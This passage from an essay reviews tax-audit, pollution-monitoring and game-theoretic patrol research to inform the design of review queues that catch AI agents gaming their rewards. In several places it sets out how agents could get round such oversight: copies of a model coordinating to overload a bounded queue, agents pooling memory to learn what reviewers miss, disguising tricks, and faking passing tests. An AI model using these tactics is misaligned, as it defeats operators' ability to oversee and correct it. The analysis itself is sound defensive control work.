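In a 1991 experiment where subjects also decided how much to work, Collins and Plumlee compared three rules for choosing whom to audit. One picked reports at random, another used reported income, and the third used both reported income and an estimate of true income. Subjects were more honest when audits targeted low reports than when everyone faced the same random chance. Reporting more income lowers the risk of an audit when low reports are targeted, but not when audits are random. Reviewing all AI agents at the same random rate has the same weakness as random audits, since an agent that gives up a large trick for a small one faces as many reviews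 as before.

Tan and Yim (2014), in *Can strategic uncertainty help deter tax evasion?*, tested a rule that makes each person's risk of an audit depend on what others do. Under the usual flat-rate rule, subjects know they face a constant chance of an audit. Under the "bounded" rule, they know only the maximum number of audits, so a cheater has to guess how many others will cheat. For example, if a tax office will audit at most two people who report a low income, and ten people do so, each has a 20% chance of an audit. If only two do, both can expect one.

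When that was fairly easy to guess, the bounded rule deterred cheating about as well as the flat-rate rule, but it worked better when guessing was hard. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Deterrence Effects of Auditing Rules* (Tan and Yim, 2010), found that the bounded rule deterred people equally well with fewer audits.

A review queue with 200 places is a bounded rule if the operator announces its capacity and uses all of it on suspicious outcomes. With 1,000 such outcomes, the review rate is 20%, and large tricks aren't worthwhile. But if agents submit more than 2,000, the rate falls below 10% and the tricks become worthwhile for all of them. People in a laboratory will struggle to coordinate this without talking to one another, but copies of one model may manage it because each can predict the others' choices from its own. The uncertainty that helped in Tan and Yim's experiment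 would then disappear. The operator could prevent this by promising a review rate instead of a number of reviews, and adding reviewers when the number of suspicious outcomes grows.

### Why the laboratory and the field disagree

Targeted audits beat random ones in the laboratory, but in Rajasthan the targeted checkpoints were the ones that failed, probably because drunk drivers could avoid them by taking another road. Subjects who wanted to avoid an audit aimed at low incomes had to report a higher income and pay more tax, which is what a tax office wants. Targeting works when the easiest way to escape attention is to behave better. In an AI review queue, it helps the operator somewhat if an agent escapes attention by replacing a large trick with a small one, but not if the agent only disguises the large trick.

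The experiments also differ in what subjects can learn from being inspected. In most tax games, an audit always reveals the true income, so subjects can learn from their audits how likely one is, but not how to cheat without being caught in one. Chilean vendors could learn both. Laboratory results therefore tend to overstate how useful extra inspections would be against someone who studies the inspector.

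Laboratory subjects also have much less at stake, usually a few dollars of the experimenter's money, while a Chilean vendor risked two weeks' earnings. High stakes make a given chance of punishment more frightening, but they also make it worth buying ice or giving up a good display to avoid it. Which effect is larger depends on how much it costs to evade punishment, and subjects in most tax games have no way to do so.

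### Slower learners than AI agents

Random assignment makes the field experiments good evidence that the schedule itself changed people's behavior, but they are weaker evidence about what happens later. The Chilean inspections lasted a month. The Rajasthan crackdown lasted up to three months, and Banerjee and colleagues followed accidents for another 90 days. The benefit of rotation persisted over those 90 days, but part of it came from drivers who hadn't yet noticed that the police had stopped checking. Neither experiment kept enforcement unpredictable for years to see whether people found a way around it.

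The drivers also seem to have learned mostly on their own. If news of a checkpoint had spread quickly, accidents should have dropped sharply over the next few nights, but Banerjee and colleagues found no such drop, and no reliable effect on neighbouring stations. Fish vendors shared more information. At markets without inspections but within 10 kilometres of an inspected circuit, 4% of vendors hid or froze hake, while none did at markets farther away.

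AI agents with a shared memory would learn from enforcement as the vendors did, but much faster. The vendors received four visits over most of a month before almost all of those still selling hake had switched to hiding or freezing it. At 101 reviews of suspicious outcomes a day, agents that pooled their results would have four reviews to learn from in about an hour.

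## What happened where audit rules and monitoring schedules were public

Chilean fish vendors needed several inspections to learn what inspectors overlooked. When an authority publishes its rule, everyone knows it from the start, so gaming ought to be at its worst. Records from Italy, Spain and the United States show how much gaming occurred, but they also suggest that publishing the rule can sometimes raise compliance.

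### A revenue target for every firm

Many tax offices, including the US Internal Revenue Service, use secret formulas to choose which firms to audit. In 1998, Italy began telling small businesses and self-employed people how to avoid an audit. *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori, 2024) describes the scheme, known as the Sector Studies, which covered taxpayers with revenues of up to €5.2 million.

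For each line of business, the tax agency and a publicly owned company fitted a statistical model to past returns. Every year the agency released free software called Gerico, which owners used to calculate their firm's presumed revenue from its costs, staff, equipment and premises. A firm that reported at least this amount was exempt from audits under the scheme, although the agency could still audit it for other reasons. Gerico came out between February and May, after the business year had ended, so owners could use it to adjust only the figures they reported, not their actual sales.

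Santoro and Fiorio (2011), in *Taxpayer behaviour when audit rules are known*, write presumed revenue as a weighted sum,

$$\sum_j B_j \hat X_j,$$

where *X̂<sub>j</sub>* is the amount of input *j* that the firm reports and *B<sub>j</sub>* is the revenue the agency expects from each unit of it. A firm could therefore lower its own threshold by leaving out an employee or a warehouse, and the agency seldom checked inputs, at least until 2006. But a firm that hides costs also raises its taxable profit, as Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022) point out in an earlier version of the Italian study. A firm that inflates its costs to offset extra revenue has the opposite problem, because higher costs raise its presumed revenue.

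### Who moves toward the threshold

In the model of Di Gregorio and colleagues, a firm with true revenue *y* declares *d* and pays tax on it at rate τ. An audit uncovers everything, and the firm then pays γ times the tax it evaded. Concealment also takes effort, *c*(*y* − *d*), which rises ever faster with the amount hidden. The firm chooses *d* to maximize

$$y-\tau d-\tau\gamma\,p(d)\,(y-d)-c(y-d).$$

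The audit probability *p*(*d*) is *p<sub>H</sub>* for declarations below the threshold and a lower *p<sub>L</sub>* for those at or above it.

As a made-up example, let *p<sub>H</sub>* be 10%, *p<sub>L</sub>* be zero and γ be 2, with a threshold of €60,000. Suppose firms hide €10,000 when they face no audits, and €200 less for each percentage point of audit risk. Firms then fall into four groups.

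| Group | True revenue | Declared revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-declarers | Below €8,000 | Nothing |
| Firms that accept the higher risk | €8,000 to €64,000 | €8,000 less than the truth |
| Bunchers | €64,000 to €70,000 | Exactly €60,000 |
| Firms safely above the threshold | Over €70,000 | €10,000 less than the truth |

The bunchers start at €64,000 because, counting the effort of concealment, a firm gains as much from hiding €4,000 at no risk as from hiding €8,000 at a 10% risk.

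Di Gregorio and colleagues treat a secret rule as one under which every firm expects the same chance of an audit. If that chance is 5%, every firm in the example hides €9,000. With 28 firms spaced €1,000 apart from €50,500 to €77,500, publishing the threshold leaves the average number of audits unchanged, because 14 firms face a 10% risk instead of 28 facing 5%. Those 14 firms each declare €1,000 more, the eight firms above €70,000 each declare €1,000 less, and the six bunchers together declare €12,000 more. Total declarations rise by €18,000, or 7% of what the firms had been hiding.

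Most of this gain comes from firms close to the threshold. If the example had 108 firms, spread from €10,500 to €117,500, publication would still add €18,000, but that would be less than 2% of the hidden revenue. Basing each firm's threshold on a good prediction therefore works better than using one figure for everybody.

### A spike in 26 million files

Di Gregorio and colleagues obtained more than 26 million Sector Studies files for the years 2007 to 2016. They compared the number of files from the first four years at each distance from the threshold with a smooth curve. In the first percentage point above the threshold, they found 9.56 extra files for every one the curve predicted.

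Most of this looks like a change in reporting. Bunching was stronger in provinces with more signs of tax evasion, and in sectors that sell to consumers, where the tax office has fewer outside records to compare with a firm's return. Firms also did not get better at hitting the threshold during the three years each statistical model stayed in use, as they should have if they had been adjusting their real output.

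Santoro and Fiorio had found a similar spike among about 23,000 manufacturing firms in 2005. The actual chance of an audit below the threshold was only about 4%, but tax consultants had apparently spread the idea that audits were automatic. Di Gregorio and Paradisi estimate that in 2007–2010 firms behaved as if the risk of an audit was 15.6% below the threshold and 10.8% above it, while figures from the tax agency imply 10.5% and 7.1%. The agency had published the threshold, but firms seem to have overestimated both the risks and the gap between them. AI agents that pooled their results would soon correct such a mistake and then respond less to the threshold.

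The spike alone can't show whether publication helped, since a firm at the threshold may have raised or lowered what it reported to get there. Two studies of a known exemption give evidence of firms reporting less. Until 2006, firms that kept full accounts were partly protected from audits, because a single year below the threshold wasn't enough to trigger one. Santoro and Fiorio found that these firms reported about 3% less relative to their thresholds. However, the difference disappeared when they included firms slightly above the threshold, and they caution that their results are only descriptive. *Do Small Businesses Respond to a Change in Tax Audit Rules?* (Santoro, 2017) has better evidence, from 71,000 small businesses before and after the government repealed the exemption. Reported profits and turnover rose among the businesses most likely to see the repeal as an increase in their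 audit risk.

### The reform of 2011

In 2011 Italy began to widen the gap in audit risk between firms that met their threshold and those that didn't. Under the new "reward regime", firms that met it gained protection from other types of audit as well, and the agency had one year less to audit them, provided their accounts passed several plausibility checks. The government promised to scrutinize other firms more closely. Sectors joined in stages, with 54 in the first year.

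Di Gregorio and colleagues sorted firms by how far they had been from the threshold in the year before their sector joined. As the model predicts, firms on both sides moved toward it, with those below complying more than before and those above complying less. The increases outweighed the decreases. Over six years, reported revenues in sectors that had joined were about 12% higher on average than they would otherwise have been, and gross profits were 16.2% higher.

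The estimates for the later years are less reliable than those for the first few. They come from comparing sectors that had joined with sectors that hadn't yet, and by 2014 only two of the 155 sectors in the comparison had not joined. The estimated effect on revenues grew from 2.4% in the first year to 20.4% in the sixth, so the years with the weakest comparison contribute most to the average. A method better suited to staggered reforms gave a similar pattern, but it could cover at most four years after a sector joined. The sample also leaves out firms that didn't file every year from 2007 to 2016, and the firms it includes were larger and more compliant than those it leaves out.

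### Would a secret rule have done worse?

The files contain no period in which the threshold was secret, so Di Gregorio and colleagues infer what secrecy would have done from the effect of the reform. They start from a flat audit rate μ and open a gap of adjustable size Δ, so that

$$p_L=\mu-\Delta,\qquad p_H=\mu+\alpha\Delta,$$

where α sets how much the risk below the threshold rises for each point that it falls above. They then prove that, under certain conditions, average declared revenue is a concave function of Δ, which means that each widening of the gap adds less than the one before. If the widening in 2011 raised declarations, the earlier step from no gap to the original one must have raised them too. The original published rule was therefore better than a flat one, even one with more audits.

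Moving from a flat 5% audit rate to 7.5% below the threshold and 2.5% above it adds €11,000 to the 28 firms' declarations. Widening the gap to 10% and zero adds only another €7,000. The first small gap has a large effect because many firms are almost indifferent between hiding a little more by declaring below the threshold and hiding a little less by declaring at it.

The proof requires that audit rates are low, that the rise in risk below the threshold is not too large compared with the fall above it, and that the number of firms does not drop too steeply just beyond the point where bunching starts. If true revenues follow a bell curve centred on the prediction, the last condition holds as long as firms hide less than one standard deviation of revenue, which seems likely.

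Using a flat rule to represent secrecy is a more serious problem, because a real tax office with a secret rule would usually aim its audits at suspiciously low reports, and taxpayers would guess this. Some or all of the Italian gain could therefore come from targeting, which beat random audits in Collins and Plumlee's experiment and doesn't require publishing the rule. To separate the effects of targeting and publication, a study would have to compare the public rule with a secret one that targeted the same firms.

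Besides widening the gap, the reform also added the plausibility checks and promised closer scrutiny of firms that fell short. If the checks or a general fear of enforcement raised reported profits, the increase is weaker evidence of the gap's own value. The proof guarantees diminishing returns only while the gap is small and doesn't specify how small, so it is unclear whether the perceived risks of 11% to 16% in the earlier version of the study are low enough.

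That earlier version reaches a similar conclusion without using the reform. Di Gregorio and Paradisi used the size of the spike and differences in local tax rates to estimate how firms respond to audit risk, then simulated what firms would report if they all expected the same risk. By their estimate, publishing the thresholds raised reported revenues by 7.7% compared with all firms expecting the lower risk, and by 6.3% compared with all firms expecting the higher risk, the one faced by firms below the threshold. However, this estimate also depends on the assumption that, under secrecy, a firm thinks its risk is the same whatever it reports.

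The Italian evidence therefore supports a published threshold fairly well over auditing everyone with equal probability. It doesn't settle whether the agency would have done even better with a secret targeted rule. As in the theory of partial disclosure, the answer depends on what people would otherwise have believed.

### Spanish firms below 6 million euros

Spain has a special tax unit for firms that report more than €6 million in annual revenue. The unit has more auditors per taxpayer than the rest of the tax authority, but tax rates are the same above and below that threshold. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) find in *Under the Radar* that firms bunch just below the threshold to avoid the stricter monitoring.

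Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez's 2015 working paper measures the response using accounts from 1995 to 2007. Firms near the line, including those that didn't react, reported an average of €94,000 less revenue, or about 1.6%. Firms that bunched cut their reported revenue by between €276,000 and €520,000, or 4.6% to 8.7%.

A firm could get below the line by selling less or by concealing sales. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez looked at what firms spent on materials and wages to distinguish between the two. If firms were only selling less, both kinds of spending should have risen as a share of revenue above the line. The wage share did rise, but the materials share fell sharply, which is consistent with firms below the line exaggerating their purchases and paying some wages off the books.

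In Spain, the response was strongest among manufacturers and wholesalers, whose sales to other businesses leave records that an auditor can trace. In Italy, bunching was strongest in sectors that sell to consumers. This difference makes sense if Spanish firms were avoiding auditors who could use those records, while Italian firms with few records were freest to report a convenient figure.

The stricter monitoring seems to work. Reported taxable profits average about 6% of revenue above the line and 5% below it, and this gap extends well beyond the firms that bunch. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez therefore recommend extending the monitoring to smaller firms. Hiding the line would address only the bunching, and the many firms far below it would still report too little.

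### Clean air one day in six

US counties must keep particulate pollution below federal limits, and those that fail face restrictions on factories and can lose highway money. To save on staff and laboratory work, many monitoring sites have measured particles on only one day in six. The Environmental Protection Agency published the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around these sites on monitored and unmonitored days.

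Around sites that measured one day in six, Zou found that particulate pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. There was no such gap around sites that measured every day, and it disappeared when a one-day-in-six site closed. Although the gap averaged 1.6%, it exceeded 7% when a county's recent readings were close to the limit and was almost zero when its air had been clean. An operator that measured only the average amount of gaming could likewise miss that agents game most when a few points decide their ranking.

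Local governments may have helped. On days when the monitors were running, officials in 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less. Large gaps were also more common where many factories made wood products. These factories pollute heavily but often run below capacity, so they can more easily choose when to cut back.

When monitors closed, pollution rose on the days they would have taken readings, and there was little sign that polluters had been moving emissions to the other five days in each six-day cycle. The schedule therefore seems to have made the air slightly cleaner one day in six. The harm is that the readings make the air look cleaner than it is, which may spare a county the stricter rules that would clean it up every day.

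The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) also found that pollution rises when certain sites are offline. According to Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026), fine-particle levels were about 9% higher on off days at some sites that measure one day in three, and about 4% higher during outages at some daily sites. Those outages don't appear on a public calendar, so at least part of the difference may have a cause other than gaming. According to E&E News' *Watchdog warns industry could foil air pollution monitors*, the Office found no evidence of malicious behaviour at any specific site.

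Publishing this schedule has little benefit, unlike publishing the Italian threshold. With the same number of measurements, the EPA could have made every day a possible monitoring day by choosing the days at random and keeping them secret. Zou explains that the EPA preferred a fixed cycle because a random one would be harder to administer. Measuring every day would also remove the gap, but 1993 figures cited by Zou put the cost at about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for measuring one day in six.

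### Which way a farming flag pushes

Publishing the rule can improve behaviour only where behaving better is the way to escape attention, as with targeted audits in the laboratory. An Italian firm below its threshold could escape attention by declaring more revenue and paying tax on it, which was what the tax agency wanted. A Spanish firm could escape attention by declaring less revenue, and a US county could do so by having clean air on the one day in six when it was monitored.

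A farming flag based on a suspicion score is closer to the Spanish line, because agents can escape it by disguising their tricks. Agents can score low without doing useful work, so publishing the cutoff can't push them to a higher standard the way the Italian threshold did.

An operator could try to copy Italy by asking for evidence of useful work and reviewing fewer of the outcomes that include it. This fails if the evidence is easy to fake, as passing test results were for the coding agents that Hu and colleagues trained. The Italian threshold had an advantage because a firm that declared extra revenue had to actually pay tax on it.

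The closest equivalent for agents may be to base the review rate on the points they earn. Suppose the operator predicts how many points honest work on each task would earn, then announces a review rate of 10.1% for outcomes that earn over 0.4 points more than predicted and 1.1% for all others. If the predictions are right, an agent that disguises a large trick still can't collect the 4 extra points without entering the first group, where the 10.1% rate deters it. If it limits its gain to 0.4 points to stay out of that group, the 1.1% rate is enough to deter it. The 200 reviews suffice as long as no more than 1,000 of the 10,000 outcomes exceed their predictions by over 0.4 points.

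Prediction errors would cause the same problem as in Italy, where firms whose true revenue was well above the threshold could hide the excess at lower risk. An agent whose honest work would earn 4 points less than predicted could farm those 4 points at a review rate of 1.1%, for an expected gain of about 3.6 points. Honest agents that did unusually well would face more reviews and might hold back. The operator would also have to base its predictions on information that agents can't alter. Otherwise, agents could make a task look more valuable than it is, much as Italian firms could lower their thresholds by underreporting their staff.

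## Deployed patrol schedules based on Stackelberg games

The EPA kept its fixed monitoring calendar because a random one would be harder to administer. Random patrols are also hard for security agencies to administer, so several agencies adopted scheduling software from Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California. The programs solve a Stackelberg game to find the best probabilities for the patrols, then use those probabilities to draw a random schedule. Police at Los Angeles International Airport (LAX) began using one in 2007, the US Federal Air Marshal Service in 2009 and the Coast Guard in 2011.

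These agencies had to make randomized rules work with real staff, and their experience is useful to anyone planning to do the same. It is much weaker evidence that the rules deterred anyone. The best test involved ticket inspections on the Los Angeles Metro, and its result is less impressive than it first looks.

### From expert estimates to a day's checkpoints

*Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai et al., 2010) reports that before 2007, LAX police alternated their road checkpoints by hand and never repeated one on two consecutive days, so anyone who saw police on a road could tell it would be clear the next day. In August 2007 the police began using ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes) to choose which inbound roads get checkpoints, and that November they also began using it to choose which terminals the bomb-sniffing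 dogs patrol.

In the process that Pita, Jain and colleagues describe in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, security experts first estimate what the police and an attacker would gain or lose if the attacker came by a given road, with and without a checkpoint there. These estimates depend on how much damage an attack from that road could do and on traffic, because officers are more likely to miss a car on a busy road. The experts repeat this for several types of attacker and estimate how likely each type is, for example 20% well-financed terrorists and 80% amateurs. In a test with two types, the best odds for placing a checkpoint on each road stayed the same whether one type made up 10% or 90% of attackers, so mistakes in that estimate may matter little.

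A solver called DOBSS then finds the odds that are best for the police, assuming that attackers of every type know the odds and choose the road that suits them best. An older method combined all the types into a single attacker, whose plan had to name a target for each type. With eight terminals and four types, there are 8⁴ (4,096) possible plans. DOBSS instead works out each type's best reply separately within one calculation. On a dog-patrol problem with 784 possible allocations, it handled four types in under 80 seconds, while the older method could handle no more than two in 20 minutes.

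Finally, ARMOR draws the schedule at random. In an example from Pita and colleagues, police have two checkpoints for three roads. Roads A and B are important, and C is much less so. The solver might assign a 70% chance to covering A and B, 15% to A and C, and 15% to B and C. ARMOR picks one pair by these odds for each time slot and shows the result in a spreadsheet. Over many draws, A and B each have a checkpoint 85% of the time, and C has one 30% of the time.

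Officers can force or forbid a checkpoint, perhaps because of a tip. If they forbid C, the draw always produces A and B, and anyone who notices will know that C is unguarded. ARMOR therefore displays a warning, which officers can ignore, when they force a combination that was very unlikely to be drawn or forbid one that was very likely. In practice they rarely change anything, but Pita, Bellamane and colleagues say in *Security Applications* that the option was important for winning the agency's confidence. Officers also disliked an early version that planned dog patrols in great detail, and preferred one that left them room to react to events.

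### 2,571 flights and 114 numbers

IRIS, or Intelligent Randomization in Scheduling, applies the same approach to air marshals on international flights. The air marshal service began piloting it in October 2009. Scheduling is harder here because a marshal in Los Angeles can only board flights that leave from there, needs time between flights and has to get home at the end. IRIS therefore assigns whole tours of flights.

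Experts also can't rate every flight. One week of test data contained 2,571 flights, and rating four payoffs for each would have meant entering 10,284 numbers. Jain and colleagues had the experts rate attributes of flights instead, and the software combined these into a value for each flight. That took 114 numbers, and would still take 114 if the number of flights doubled. An operator with thousands of kinds of task could likewise estimate the gains from farming by rating features that many tasks share.

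### Attackers who make mistakes

The Coast Guard has used PROTECT to schedule boat patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011. Shieh, An and colleagues describe it in *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond*. It differs from ARMOR and IRIS mainly in how it models the attacker. The earlier programs assume a perfectly rational attacker, who always strikes the target with the highest expected payoff, even when another is almost as good. Experiments suggest that people choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always.

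PROTECT uses a "quantal response" model to allow for this. The probability that the attacker chooses target *i* is

$$q_i=\frac{e^{\lambda G_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda G_j}},$$

where *G<sub>i</sub>* is the attacker's expected payoff from that target and λ measures how closely the attacker follows the payoffs. At λ = 0 the attacker picks at random, and as λ grows the attacker becomes perfectly rational. If two targets are worth 2 and 1, an attacker with a λ of 1.5 picks the better one 82% of the time, and one with a λ of 4 picks it 98% of the time.

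After talking to Coast Guard experts, Shieh and colleagues estimated that λ was between 0.5 and 4. They chose 1.5, which gave the best average result over that range. Nobody has measured λ for terrorists, and they leave the choice of a value to future work.

Assuming perfect rationality also makes a schedule fragile. The best defence against a perfectly rational attacker tends to leave several targets tied as the most attractive, as in the earlier example with one guard and two targets. If a crew misses a patrol at one of them, that target becomes the most attractive. PROTECT's schedules usually leave only one target in the worst position, so a random slip is less likely to matter. When Shieh and colleagues simulated patrols whose coverage of each target was off by up to 10 or 20 percentage points, PROTECT's schedule did better than the one designed for a perfectly rational attacker at every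 λ they tried.

The lottery with 101 and 99 reviews has a similar weakness, because it makes farming only slightly worse than honest work. A large trick has an expected payoff of −0.04 points. An agent that chose between this trick and honest work by the formula above, with a λ of 1.5, would farm 48.5% of the time. To cut that to 5%, the operator would have to lower the payoff to about −2 points by reviewing 15% of suspicious outcomes. To do the same for small tricks, the operator would have to review 6.5% of the ordinary class, or nearly 600 outcomes a day.

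The right λ depends on the scale of the payoffs, so these figures are only illustrative. Training on rewards will probably make agents follow small payoff differences more closely over time. Until then, an operator needs a wider margin than the theory for perfectly rational agents suggests.

### Simulations, endorsements and arrests

Computer scientists usually evaluate a program by its speed or by proving that its answers are optimal. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, who assessed ARMOR, warn that such evidence may be largely irrelevant to a security system. The published evidence for the patrol programs is uneven:

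| System | Simulation | Expert judgement | Arrests or finds | Controlled trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARMOR | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| IRIS | Yes | Yes, details secret | No | No |
| PROTECT | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Los Angeles Metro fare patrols | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

In simulations, the programs' schedules did much better than evenly random ones. Using payoffs from LAX, Jain and colleagues found that three dog teams on ARMOR's odds averaged a score of 1.11 for the police, while six teams spread evenly at random averaged −1.47. On the largest set of flights, even odds did 19% worse than IRIS, though the researchers had to make up the payoffs. But these tests score each schedule by the quantity the programs maximize, against an attacker who behaves exactly as the programs assume, so even odds could not have won. The tests are useful for judging how much uneven odds would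 help if the model were right.

Senior LAX police officers credited ARMOR with making the airport safer. The Coast Guard had a team of mock attackers assess Boston before and after it began using PROTECT, and the team concluded that deterrence had improved. But the same team had also given boat crews better guidance on how to patrol, so the improvement can't be attributed to the software alone.

Boston's patrol records show that before PROTECT, patrols were concentrated on one day of the week and scarce on another, and the most valuable areas didn't consistently get the most visits. Afterwards, the weekly gap disappeared and valuable areas got the most visits on most days. The software clearly produced a better schedule by its own standards, but the records don't cover how attackers responded.

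Arrest counts are harder to interpret. LAX checkpoints turned up four drug offences in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, but Jain and colleagues caution that the number of checkpoints also changed. Coast Guard crews in Boston also reported more illicit activity after PROTECT was introduced. These increases could mean that patrols were going to better places, or that more people were breaking the law.

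### Why an absence of attacks proves little

Terrorist attacks are so rare that a few years without one are weak evidence that a patrol schedule works. Suppose an airport would suffer one attack every 20 years on average without effective patrols. The chance of five years without an attack is 78% if its patrol schedule is useless and 88% if the schedule halves the risk. Attackers might also have chosen another airport, or given up for reasons unrelated to patrols.

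A long experiment would be difficult too. Jain and colleagues considered switching between old and new schedules for six months to a year, but everything else that affects security would have to stay the same. Attackers watching during that time would also respond to a mixture of the two schedules. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues add the ethical objection that an agency would knowingly give some travellers worse protection.

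GAO, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, reported in *Aviation Security* (2017) that the air marshals' parent agency had no data on their effectiveness. Officials told the auditors that deterrence was "difficult to model, measure, and quantify", quoted in Truthout's *Government Watchdog Questions Value of Post-9/11 Travel Security Measures*. GAO recommended looking for ways to assess deterrence, starting with the marshals. In July 2024, almost 15 years after the IRIS pilot began, an inspector general found that the agency still lacked baseline goals for measuring the effectiveness of the marshals' daily work, according to Government Executive (2024).

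### Fare checks on the Los Angeles Metro

Fare dodging happens every day, so researchers can count it. In 2013 the Los Angeles Metro had no gates to stop passengers who hadn't paid, so it relied on officers to check tickets. Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014), in *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, first had to deal with interruptions, because in four out of five early trials officers fell behind schedule when they stopped to write a citation or handle some other problem. Once they missed a train, the rest of the schedule was often useless.

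In one simulation, riders responded to the odds of being checked, and officers abandoned their schedule after a delay. A 5% chance of delay raised the share of riders who dodged the fare from 11% to 74%. To fix this, the researchers computed odds for an officer's next move from every station at every time. A phone app could then give officers a new schedule from wherever a delay had left them.

The trial ran on 21 weekdays in July and August 2013 on the Blue Line, which had 22 stations. Each day, two officers patrolled for up to two hours. They followed game-theoretic schedules on 11 days. On the other 10, they followed uniform random schedules, which gave every possible next move the same chance. The researchers alternated the two types from day to day, at matching times, instead of assigning days at random. Nobody told the officers which type they were following. "Captures" in the table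 include warnings, citations and arrests.

| Average per 30 minutes | Game-theoretic | Uniform random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Captures | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Warnings | 10.42 | 6.48 |
| Citations | 5.03 | 3.07 |
| Captures per passenger checked | 16.0% | 15.7% |

Officers caught 63% more fare dodgers with the game-theoretic schedules, and almost all of the increase came from checking more people. At the uniform schedule's capture rate of 15.7%, checking 96.77 passengers would have produced about 15.2 captures, so the extra checks account for about 5.6 of the 6 additional captures. The software used ridership data to send officers to busy trains and stations, but it didn't noticeably steer them toward places where a larger share of riders were dodging fares.

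That is still a gain in productivity, but a much simpler rule might have achieved it. Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed schedule covering only the busiest places might have done as well or better in the short run, but they had no time to test one. They argue for randomness because riders would eventually learn a fixed schedule. The trial couldn't test this either, because one pair of officers working at most two hours a day gave riders little chance to learn any pattern. The schedules also alternated, so any riders who did adapt would have been responding to both.

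The app let officers pick a new location if they thought the current one was a waste of time. They did this eight times on days with uniform random schedules and never on game-theoretic days. The game-theoretic schedules were therefore compared with random schedules that officers had partly corrected, which makes the difference more impressive. However, the statistical tests treated about 54 half-hour periods as independent. Periods on the same day share the same officers and much the same crowds, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if the periods were independent.

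The results also cast doubt on the simulations' assumption that riders dodge the fare whenever the expected fine is below the $1.50 ticket price. In simulations of the Red Line with six patrol units, about 80% of riders dodged under the uniform schedule. In the Blue Line trial, with a single patrol, officers caught only 16% of the passengers they checked. Many real riders evidently pay even when dodging would save them money, or overestimate the risk. AI agents trained to maximize their scores may behave more like the simulated riders.

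A later trial on the Metro aimed patrols at theft and other opportunistic crime. An and Tambe report five citations and two arrests over two days in *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview*, but they give no figures for any other schedule.

### Which systems are still in use

In June 2016 Tambe said all his group's applications were still in use, according to Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016). Armorway, a company run by his former students, had taken over ARMOR, and the Coast Guard was using PROTECT in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and Houston.

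There is little evidence of use after that. On an undated web page, the U.S. Coast Guard states that its Boston station "continues using PROTECT", but the text closely matches the agency's *Resource Allocation Modeling Through Game Theory* (2012). The air marshals revised their deployment strategy in March 2018 to cover more high-risk missions that they typically learn about 72 hours ahead, according to HSToday's *Federal Air Marshals Suffer from Scheduling Unpredictability, Sleep Deprivation*. It is unclear whether they kept IRIS or whether ARMOR and PROTECT are still running in 2026. The strongest recent field evidence for unpredictable patrols comes from the rotating checkpoints in Rajasthan, where police didn't use a game-theoretic model to set the odds.

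### From patrols to a review queue

The patrol programs assign a fixed number of officers at random, using weighted odds, and an operator can assign 200 reviews in the same way. But the weighting has to cover how all the reviews are divided. IRIS scheduled marshals on international flights, and GAO later recommended that the service give more consideration to risk when dividing marshals between international and domestic flights. An operator could make the same mistake by setting careful odds within each team of reviewers but dividing work between the teams out of habit.

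Operators should also expect reviewers to depart from the draw, as the Metro officers did. Suppose reviewers replace 10 of the 101 suspicious outcomes drawn for review that day with others that look more interesting. An agent that knows how to look boring then faces a review rate of 9.1%, below the 10% needed to deter large tricks, and gains an average of 0.36 points from each large trick. The operator should log every replacement and calculate review rates from the reviews actually done. The operator could also add a warning like ARMOR's for when replacements push any group's review rate below its threshold.

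The log will sometimes look suspicious even when the draw is fair. Coast Guard staff asked whether PROTECT was broken because it had scheduled no patrols to start at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in a 60-day test. With 60 random draws from 24 hours, about two hours should go unused on average. Staff also worried that one area kept coming up, which happened because it was far more valuable than the areas that rarely did. An operator needs to be able to explain such results, or reviewers will start adjusting a random draw that already works.

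The biggest difference between a review queue and airport security is the number of offenders. ARMOR models a single, carefully planned attack. An and Tambe contrast this with poaching and street crime, where many people offend repeatedly with less planning, and defenders can use past offences to update their patrols. A review queue is closer to these cases. The operator can adjust its odds as it learns which tricks are common, but it should base these changes partly on a random sample. Its other records mostly cover places where reviewers already expected to find farming.

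An and Tambe also describe "audit games", which resemble a review queue more closely than patrols do. An organization such as a hospital checks whether employees have looked at private records without a good reason. It has too few auditors to investigate every suspicious case, so it chooses both how often to inspect and how severely to punish. Harsher punishment lets the organization inspect less often, but creates a hostile workplace and makes employees less productive. In the queue, a loss larger than 36 points would make honest agents lose more whenever a reviewer made a mistake.

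Police checkpoints and dog patrols are also visible, so people can estimate the odds and feel watched even when nobody stops them. Agents can't see reviewers at work, which is another reason to announce the rates and report every review.

Unlike airports, operators have enough outcomes to test deterrence directly. An operator could apply different flagging rules to two groups of agents and have reviewers check 400 randomly chosen outcomes from each group. If the reviewers are reliable, this would be enough to distinguish a 10% farming rate from a 5% rate, and it would take four days of the staff's time. The test requires that the groups share no memory and that agents have time to adapt to the rules before the operator samples their outcomes.

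## The secrecy of tax-audit selection scores

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps its flagging rule secret, whereas patrol planners assume that attackers know the odds and hide only each day's random draw. The IRS ranks tax returns by a discriminant function (DIF) score and picks many of its audits from the top of the ranking, but it doesn't publish the formula or tell taxpayers their scores. It has used DIF scores since 1971, so there are decades of records on what a secret flagging rule finds and what it gets wrong, but very little evidence on whether the secrecy makes people more honest.

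### How the IRS builds and uses the score

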